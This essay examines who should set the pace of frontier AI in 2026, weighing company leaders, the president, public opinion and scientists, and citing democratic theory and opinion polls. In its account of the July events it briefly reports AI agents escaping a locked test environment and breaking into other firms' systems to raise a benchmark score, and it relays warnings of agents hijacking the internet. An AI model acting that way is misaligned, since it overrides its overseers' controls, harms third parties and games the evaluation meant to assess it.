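# Public opinion and scientific institutions as guides to AI policy

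## The dispute over who sets the pace of AI

The pace of AI is the speed at which companies develop more capable AI systems. Policy could slow, pause or speed up that work. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a few companies build. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Their leaders now describe superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, as something to plan for.

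During 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Polls found that most Americans agreed, but President Donald Trump refused. The dispute that followed was over both how dangerous AI is and who has the authority to set its pace. Chief executives who warn that AI is moving too fast also help decide how fast it moves, and a president who disagrees with them can point to his election. The public has a claim to be heard too, because it will live with the results. So do scientists outside the companies, who may understand the risks better than politicians do and have less money at stake than executives.

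### Who decides now

Company executives make most of the decisions that affect the pace of AI. They choose when to begin pretraining (the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data), how many researchers work on new capabilities and how many on safety, and when a model goes on sale. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also chose to pause or delay their own companies' training in 2026. OpenAI paused training in July after a security breach. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September and that Anthropic did the same in November.

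Competition limits AI companies' freedom to set their own pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory: all the companies might prefer a slower race, but any one that slows alone falls behind, so each keeps going. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

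Investors influence pace less directly, by paying for the computing and expecting growth in return. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a handful of "unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' cash, and thought this likely to lead to the worst outcomes. In September, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

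The US government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let officials review their most advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that he had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the text, telling reporters he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. A May draft had proposed a 90-day review period, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and the signed order cut it to 30 days. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, complained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that the White House had disclosed too little about its reviews for companies, Congress or allies to judge how rigorous they were.

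Congress could bind the companies by law, but *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described it as divided and inactive in mid-September. The states have led on regulation instead, and politicians in Washington have argued over whether a federal law should override state laws.

### From the July letter to the November delay

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment. Axios reported that the agents got online and broke into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to strengthen its defences.

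A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. By the next day, the count had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the means to slow development in case the need arose, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In its own statement of support, OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future".

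On 12 September, Amodei (2026) dropped the conditional and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities now. The first, he wrote, was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-out. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

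Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because, he said, researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time, so nobody could have used the extra time well. He believed that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

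Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. Google's AI leadership joined them, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The wider technology industry was split. Karpf agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected that the proposal came from Anthropic, which was winning the race it proposed to slow. He also did not think the industry should police itself.

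Trump rejected the idea the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, without saying what kind, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces," according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His main argument was rivalry with China. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Within days he was calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helped China. Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, saw little common ground left for a coordinated slowdown.

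The government gave a more considered reply on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and the accord allows for future "laws or regulations". The administration thus adopted something close to the first step of Amodei's plan, but no limit on speed. Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Amodei signed but told reporters the pact was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

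On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also outlined a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Altman and OpenAI's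 president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence.

Others thought this far too little. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed, he wanted development to resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

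### Informing a decision, vetoing it and making it

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Few people would disagree, because having a say can mean almost anything. Separating three roles makes the idea clearer.

People who *inform* a decision supply findings or opinions that the decision-makers are free to ignore. People who hold a *veto* can block a course of action but cannot choose what happens instead. People who *make* the decision choose among the options and are accountable for the result.

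The arrangements of 2026 fit fairly easily on this scale. Under the June order, officials who review a model inform the company; participation is voluntary, so the review gives them no power to hold the model back. Embedded evaluators also inform, since they check and report, but they would gain a veto if a law barred companies from continuing to train without their approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a bipartisan bill in Congress that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, which would give the state a veto. Nguyen wanted Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could set and enforce rules for the companies, and such a body would make decisions.

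The strength of a veto depends on what happens when nobody uses it or nobody can agree. Doubt and deadlock stop development if companies need consent to go ahead, but let it continue if the government needs consent to restrict them. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence favors the first arrangement, calling for a ban that lasts until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

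The public and scientists can take up these roles through several kinds of institution:

- In an *opinion poll*, researchers put the same questions to a sample of people and estimate from the answers what the whole population thinks. Respondents usually answer on the spot, without preparation.
- A *citizens' assembly* is a body of people chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations.
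- A *national academy* is a self-governing body of elected scientists that advises government and the public. The US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society are examples.
- In a *scientific assessment*, an appointed panel reviews what researchers know about a subject and writes up the result for policymakers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate, and the United Nations now has a panel for AI.

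All four ordinarily inform. A government could give any of them more power, for example by promising in advance to follow an assembly's recommendations.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

How dangerous a given system is, and how quickly Chinese companies would catch up if American ones slowed down, are questions of fact. They may be very hard to answer, and the answers may only be probabilities, but evidence bears on them and some people can judge it better than others. How much risk is acceptable, and for what gain, is a question of value, and knowing how a botnet works gives an engineer no special authority to answer it.

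The 2026 dispute involves questions of both fact and value, often in the same sentence. Amodei's warning about the internet was a forecast, and Trump's view that such warnings were exaggerated was a competing judgement about the same facts. Trump's argument about China raised both kinds of question. Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down is a question of fact. The answer depends partly on how far American businesses have already turned to freely downloadable Chinese models, which Nguyen thought a slowdown by the leading companies would not affect. How much of that lead a country should give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe is a question of value, as is how much weight to give the benefits of going faster. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

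Sorting a disagreement this way can show what would settle it. Amodei and Lifland both want the risk to be very small. Amodei thought an extra year or two might help a great deal. Lifland expected to need many years, and since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concluded that safety probably required an international agreement. Much of their disagreement is therefore factual, and better evidence about how hard the safety problem is could in principle narrow it. The same evidence would help less if two people agreed on the odds of disaster but disagreed about whether a cure for cancer was worth the risk.

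Questions of fact and questions of value are not always easy to separate. A panel asked whether a model is "safe" has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on whether it would be worse to hold back a harmless system or release a dangerous one. Scientists who answer with a plain yes or no have made that choice for everyone, perhaps without noticing. They can leave more of it to others by reporting probabilities, the harms they counted and the assumptions they made. Conversely, someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down is expressing a value, but the answer also depends on beliefs about what AI can do and what a slowdown would achieve, and those beliefs can be wrong.

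## Arguments for and against following public opinion

People who want AI policy to follow public opinion may think that the public has a right to decide, or that it is likely to decide well. Evidence that voters know little about AI seriously weakens the second claim. It weakens the first less, since people can have a right to decide about things they misunderstand, as patients do when they refuse an operation. Most of the arguments below rest on one of these claims, and replies work best when they address that claim.

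### A say for the people at risk

The usual democratic argument is that a decision that gravely affects people should take account of what they think. People may lose their livelihoods or their lives because of frontier AI, even if they never use it, so they deserve a say in how fast companies build it. *The Right to AI* (2025) takes this principle from the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas and applies it to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. The chapter *Democratising Risk* applies similar reasoning to researchers who study human extinction. Their risk estimates rest on moral as well as factual assumptions, and their advice could do more harm than good. The chapter therefore urges them to state their assumptions openly and democratise their judgement.

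The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that being affected by a decision, even deeply, does not entitle a person to a share in it. If four men propose marriage to one woman, her answer will change all their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it.

Nozick's example of a woman choosing among suitors works because none of them had a claim to marry her. People do have a claim against being killed or injured by somebody else's project, so a narrower premise is still defensible, namely that those whom a project exposes to serious harm should have a say in whether it goes ahead. That premise covers Amodei's fear of AI agents taking over the internet. It does not obviously cover a translator who loses customers to a cheaper program, because people have always lost customers to competitors and few expected a vote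 on it. The premise also leaves open how much say people should have, since a consultation, an election and a binding referendum would all give them some.

### Whether using AI amounts to consent

Defenders of the companies can answer that the public has already expressed its opinion of AI as customers. They can argue that the millions who use AI have consented to it, because nobody forces them to use a chatbot and people who freely use a product accept its risks. This is a commercial version of John Locke's claim, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that anyone who even travels freely on a country's roads has tacitly consented to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on it, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

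Hume's reply applies fairly well to some AI users. Workers who dislike AI may use it because their employers expect them to or because their rivals use it. Even willing users have agreed to rather little. Someone who pays for a chatbot to correct her letters has accepted that it may make mistakes, but that hardly means she has approved of the company's plan to use her money to build superintelligence.

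The argument fails for people who do not use AI. A household that buys cheap electricity from a badly built dam may accept the risk of a power cut, but it cannot accept the risk of a flood on behalf of the village downstream. The villagers cannot avoid that risk by refusing to buy the electricity. Similarly, if AI agents damaged hospitals' computers, patients would suffer whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

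Companies do not need the agreement of every person at risk. Requiring it would give each person a veto, and somebody would veto any policy, including a slowdown. For example, a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover did not consent to the delay. Since unanimous consent is impossible for any policy, the decision has to be made by some collective procedure.

### Who elected the company leaders

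The usual collective procedure is an election. In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that so few companies and people were making the decisions about AI. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected Amodei and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). CBS News' own write-up, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, includes the remark about discomfort but omits the exchange about elections. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was still uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power over AI had concentrated.

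Critics use this admission to argue that the heads of AI companies have no business imposing a grave risk on other people. Doing so takes authority, which in a democracy comes from the people or their representatives, and neither has given these executives any. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this case at length in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) in November 2026, after Amodei had written that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) also reported Amodei's remark. Lovely wrote that for a technology this powerful, a democratic process would begin with whether to build it at all, and he complained that companies ask the public only about the details. Anthropic and a nonprofit had once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude,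 but the company kept full control over what to do with their suggestions.

A defender of the companies can reply that Henry Ford had no mandate from voters either. In a market economy, people don't need one to do what the law allows, and voters who dislike the results can elect a legislature to change the law. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, likewise saw nothing wrong with Amodei's lack of a mandate. This argument is good for most products, because buyers bear most of the harm and courts can make the seller pay for the rest. It is weaker when the harm is too large for any company to compensate, and weaker still when legislators have not acted. When the interview aired, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety. Amodei himself cited his discomfort as a reason for regulation.

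Asked on CBS in September 2026 whether he would give the technology to the government, Amodei said that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He preferred some kind of joint governance by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Lovely found this inadequate because Amodei also thinks that extraordinarily powerful AI could arrive in 2027, and asked readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to giving governments a say. Amodei's worry about abuse by governments is reasonable, but it is an argument for courts, treaties and divided powers, and it gives him no authority in the meantime.

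Lovely went further and wrote of the race to build AI, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* also predicts that voters would probably end the whole endeavour, and cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But people can feel more concerned than excited about a technology, as many do about surgery, without being willing to vote to abolish it.

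Even if the argument about authority succeeds, it gives the decision to elected officials such as Trump, who may disagree with the polls. Someone who thinks public opinion should prevail over Trump's refusal must also argue that the 2024 election did not settle the question. This argument has some merit, because each voter had only one vote to express views on prices, immigration, abortion and every other issue, so a vote for Trump was weak evidence of the voter's opinion on superintelligence.

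### Opinion as a check on concentrated interests

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. A company that stands to gain billions of dollars from a rule will pay for lobbyists. Millions of people who each stand to lose a little mostly will not, because each can hope that others will pay. Politicians therefore hear too much from the companies. If they paid more attention to public opinion, they would also hear from the people who don't lobby, and policy would serve the general interest better.

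Concentrated interests can also use public opinion, which weakens the argument that it works against them. In 2025, when a US senator expressed alarm at an AI-powered cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun thought that frightening studies would lead legislators to regulate freely downloadable models out of existence. Meta published such models, so he was not a neutral observer, but the mechanism he described is familiar. Companies and their investors also pay to influence elections directly. Rogelberg reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to a political fund that supported AI regulation and opposed other funds backed by investors in its rival OpenAI.

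Public opinion is also a weak check when people do not vote on it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, observes in *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) that polls showed majorities for legalising marijuana, limiting politicians' terms and providing universal health insurance years before politicians took these ideas up, and it finds this encouraging for AI safety. The examples are less encouraging than they look, since members of Congress still face no term limits. The outcome often depends on an issue's salience, which is how much people care about it compared with other issues, and a large majority that cares little can lose for decades to a small minority that cares a great deal.

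### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet offered a reason to think that the public might be correct. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose also that all voters are equally reliable, that each is more likely than not to choose the right answer, and that their votes are statistically independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

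If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of correctly answering a factual question, such as whether Chinese companies would overtake American ones within two years if the Americans slowed down for one, then on average about 551 of them will be right. A majority needs only 501. The number of correct votes varies by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical size of that variation) equal to the square root of 1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 16 votes. For the majority to be wrong, the number of correct votes would have to fall about 50 below the average. That is more than three standard deviations, and it happens less than once in a thousand tries. The exact probability of a correct majority is the sum of the probabilities of getting 501 correct votes, 502, and so on up to 1,001.

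| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time | If each is right 51% of the time | If each is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 53% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |

If each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, as in the 45% column, the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. On a question where ordinary experience misleads people, polling more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem doesn't establish whether people have a 45% or 55% chance of being right on a question about AI, and it would be rash to assume either for a technology that changes every few months.

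Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their errors independent, because they may all have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose the news is fair on three questions out of four, and on those each voter has a 60% chance of being right. On the fourth, the news is misleading and the chance falls to 40%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average, as before. But a majority of 1,001 voters is almost always right when the news is fair and almost never right when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time. Adding a million voters would not help, so a single adviser who was right 80% of the time would do better than the majority.

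A majority is even less reliable when voters copy the same person. Suppose each of the 1,001 voters has a 20% chance of repeating a favourite politician's view, and otherwise judges alone with a 55% chance of being right. When the politician is wrong, each voter's chance of being right drops to 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, and the majority is nearly always wrong too. If the politician is right only 55% of the time, the majority is also right about 55% of the time, no better than a single voter judging alone. This is a reason to be wary of a poll about AI taken a week after Trump and the heads of the AI companies have told their followers what to think.

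Mathematicians have tried to repair the theorem by requiring only that votes be independent after accounting for everything that influences several voters at once. According to the encyclopedia's entry, these shared influences sometimes lead most people to the wrong answer, as when lying witnesses look honest. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones if people are competent more often than not across the situations they face, but no group becomes infallible. The same limits apply to expert panels, because scientists who learned from the same textbooks and rely on the same companies for data also share sources of error.

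The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer before anyone votes, as questions of fact do. Some philosophers think questions of value also have correct answers, but they would still have to show that voters tend to find them. Unless that is shown, a large majority on a question of value is good evidence of what people want, but no evidence that they are right to want it.

The argument for following the majority then has to rest on fairness. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only procedure that always gives a result (counting ties), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Voters who want equal treatment on questions of value therefore have a strong reason to accept majority rule. But AI policy usually offers more than two options, and Condorcet himself found that majority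 preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose the public is split into three equal groups. The first prefers a pause to a slowdown and a slowdown to a race. The second prefers a slowdown, then a race, then a pause. The third wants a race, but would take a pause over a slowdown, which they think would give away America's lead without making anyone safer. Two-thirds then prefer a pause to a slowdown, two-thirds prefer a slowdown to a race, and two-thirds prefer a race to a pause, so whichever policy is chosen, a pollster could truthfully report that a large majority prefers a particular alternative.

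### Government that waits for public demand

Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, sees a different role for public opinion, which is to determine when the government acts. In an interview recorded in September 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government reacts to it. He was defending the government against people who want it to act before the public does.

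Ball argued that early rules are hard to undo because companies and officials build on them. Nobody yet knows what the AI industry will look like, including whether its products will become a cheap commodity or make a few companies as powerful as Standard Oil once was. In his view, a government that imposes its guess about the future on millions of people should be much surer than a person making a bet. He concluded that the government should mostly wait until the problem takes shape and people demand action. He allowed exceptions for well-understood threats, such as attacks on today's encryption by quantum computers, and for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. He opposed one California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025, after new models impressed him.

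Waiting for an accident before regulating is sensible when society can survive the accident and learn from it. People died in car crashes for decades while governments worked out speed limits and seat belt rules. Waiting is a poor rule when the first serious accident may leave no chance to respond, or may spread before a legislature can meet. Ball partly concedes this, since he thinks government is best placed to handle rare catastrophes, which markets and insurers handle inefficiently.

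If polls show that most Americans in 2026 want slower AI development, the public impulse Ball described has arguably arrived, and his principle would now give the government a reason to act. Ball could answer that the public can identify a problem without knowing which law would solve it, and he has objected to a ban on superintelligence. He also expects therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions to use new rules to protect jobs, leaving AI overregulated. That objection is weaker against a rule that covers only frontier training, since few therapists, for example, would gain from it.

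### Voters' reasons to stay uninformed

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters are ignorant of politics for a good reason. Learning about a policy takes time, and the knowledge helps a voter only if it changes her vote and her vote changes the result, which it almost never does. A policy based on public opinion therefore relies on views that most voters had little reason to check.

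Voters have little incentive to learn about AI policy. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that one American's vote had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the right AI policy were worth $10,000 to a voter, her chance of securing it by voting well would be worth about a sixtieth of a cent. The time she would spend reading one article about AI is worth more than that. She has even less reason to study before answering a poll, because polls don't decide policy.

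The calculation is different for a voter who cares about other people. A policy worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans is worth $30 billion in all, and one sixty-millionth of that is $500, enough to justify a few evenings' reading. Voters can also do well without reading much. Arthur Lupia's 1994 study of five insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured, voted much as well-informed people did. For AI in 2026, this shortcut gives conflicting signals, because several heads of AI companies wanted a slowdown and much of the wider technology industry did not. A voter who judges a policy by its supporters therefore needs to know which supporters to trust. Citizens' assemblies are another remedy for voters' lack of knowledge, since they give their members the time and a reason to learn.

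Jason Brennan drew a harsher conclusion in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compared voters to jurors, who would wrong a defendant if they convicted him without listening to the evidence. Voters also hold power over other people's lives and property, and Brennan argued that people have a right to have such power used competently and in good faith. He thought most voters fail to do this, so he was willing to consider epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In one version, a democratic legislature would pass laws as usual, and a body of well-informed citizens could veto them.

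David Estlund had already answered much of this in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that knowing more than other people about a subject does not make anyone their boss. Experts also disagree about who the experts are, and any test used to select them would probably favour some social groups over others. Company executives would struggle to invoke Brennan's principle, because it requires good faith as well as competence. Amodei has said that Anthropic is "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that kind of pressure would cast doubt on a juror's good faith.

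### Answers that are not opinions

Philip Converse doubted that many ignorant people had firm political views. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the pattern fitted a simple model in which under a fifth of people had a real and stable opinion and everyone else answered more or less at random. If many survey answers are random in this way, a politician who follows the survey is partly following noise.

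Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions. A person with a settled view may waver between "agree" and "strongly agree", or read an ambiguous sentence differently two years later. Once he allowed for such errors, opinions looked far more stable. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random answers cancel out across a large sample, so the public as a whole can have sensible and steady opinions even if many of its members do not.

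Answers from people with no real opinion cancel out in a poll only if they split about evenly. Suppose that 20 people in 100 have a real opinion on pausing AI, with 15 in favour and 5 against, and the other 80 toss a coin. The poll will show about 55% in favour, which understates the majority among people with real opinions but shows the correct majority side. Now suppose that 5 of the 20 favour a pause and 15 oppose it, and that the question's wording leads 48 of the other 80 to answer in favour. The poll will show 53% in favour of a pause, although three-quarters of the people with real opinions oppose it. The weaker people's opinions are, the more a reader of polls has to know about the questions. Experiments can measure how much wording changes answers about AI.

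### Burke on representatives

Edmund Burke defended going against public opinion in a speech to the voters of Bristol on 3 November 1774, just after they had elected him to Parliament. He said that a representative owes his constituents his judgement as well as his effort, and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgement to their opinion. He argued that good decisions depend on hearing the arguments, so members of Parliament should not be bound by instructions from voters hundreds of miles away who had missed the debate. Burke still thought members should give great weight to voters' wishes, even though they did not have to obey them.

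Burke's argument is the best defence available to a president who refuses a slowdown that most people want. Trump has access to intelligence about China that the public does not. But Burke was defending conclusions reached through deliberation, so a Congress that has hardly debated the question cannot use his argument to justify its inaction. Nor can the heads of AI companies use it, because they represent no constituents. Hanna Pitkin added in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative may depart from what constituents want, but should have good reasons in terms of their interests and be able to explain them.

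Burke's voters could also remove him. He gave up the contest for Bristol in 1780, when it was clear that he would lose, partly because his support for Irish trade and for Catholics had angered the city. Elections are a good safeguard against mistakes that a successor can reverse. Americans will next choose a president in November 2028. If Amodei was right in September 2026 about how soon AI agents could take over the internet, voting out the people who ignored the public would come too late to help much.

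### Benefits to other people

A majority can vote for policies that deprive other people of things they need. An AI slowdown would delay any treatments AI would help discover, and some sick people cannot wait for them. It is unfair for healthy voters, who would lose little from the delay, to impose it on people who would die because of it, so majority support alone does not justify a slowdown.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this thinking further than most people would. He would accept a substantial risk of human extinction to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) if the only alternative were stopping AI entirely. He argues that extinction merely rearranges deaths that would happen anyway. He grants that for a utilitarian, who judges policies by the total wellbeing they produce, the answer depends on the numbers.

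A simple calculation shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the value placed on each future. If a future without advanced AI is worth *A*, a good future with it is worth *B*, and extinction is worth zero, then building it with a probability *p* of extinction is better when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *A*, that is, when *p* is less than 1 − *A*/*B*. If advanced AI would make the future twice as good, building it is better at any risk below 50%. If it would make the future a tenth better, the limit is about 9%. Few people would let a stranger choose *A* and *B* for them, which is a reason to ask the public about these values.

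However, the dispute of 2026 is mostly about slowing down, and the same arithmetic favours caution there. Suppose the risk is 10% and a delay would cost 1% of the value of a good future, *B*. Going ahead at once is worth 0.90 × *B*. Delaying is worth more if it reduces the risk to 9%, since 0.91 × 0.99 is just over 0.90. A patient who dies during the delay still has a valid complaint, however large the total benefit, but so would people who died because others refused to wait, and there might be many more of them.

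### People outside the country

American polls leave out about 96% of humanity. If exposure to serious harm entitles people to a say, then Kenyans and Indonesians are entitled to one too, and a policy that follows American opinion ignores most of the people with a claim to be heard. Their views may also differ from Americans' views. People in China, for example, have been far more enthusiastic about AI in international surveys. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of including everyone affected, taken seriously, would give practically everyone in the world a vote on a great many decisions. The principle might also extend to people not yet born, who would be affected by extinction but cannot be polled.

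American voters don't represent everyone affected by AI, but five chief executives are a narrower group still, and a president answers only to those same voters. Joint governance by several elected governments, as Amodei suggested, would include more people, though not those living under unelected governments. Until such an arrangement exists, the United States government has the most direct legal power over the American companies at the frontier, and American voters have the best chance of making it use that power. Their opinions therefore have more influence than anyone else's, though they are no more representative. Their claim is strongest when they ask for limits on dangers that American companies create for everyone, and weakest when they ask the rest of the world to share a risk so that America can stay ahead.

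## What opinion polls show about the pace of AI

In 2026, five American pollsters asked about the pace of AI, and each found a majority that thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. The majorities ranged from 55% to 77%. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the questions and results.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
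|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | 64% | 76% | 54% | Leaners counted with parties |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | 77% | Not published | Not published | Not published |

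Three of the pollsters asked people to judge the pace of AI. The Economist and the polling company YouGov asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" Of those polled, 71% answered "too quickly", 21% thought the pace about right and 1% thought it too slow. AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI technology in the United States was "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or moving at about the right speed. About 27% thought the speed right and 8% wanted it faster. Fox News asked about the pace of "the use of artificial intelligence", and 33% thought it about right. Because Fox asked about use, a patient who resents talking to a chatbot at the doctor's office could answer that AI is moving too quickly without having any view on how fast companies train new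 models.

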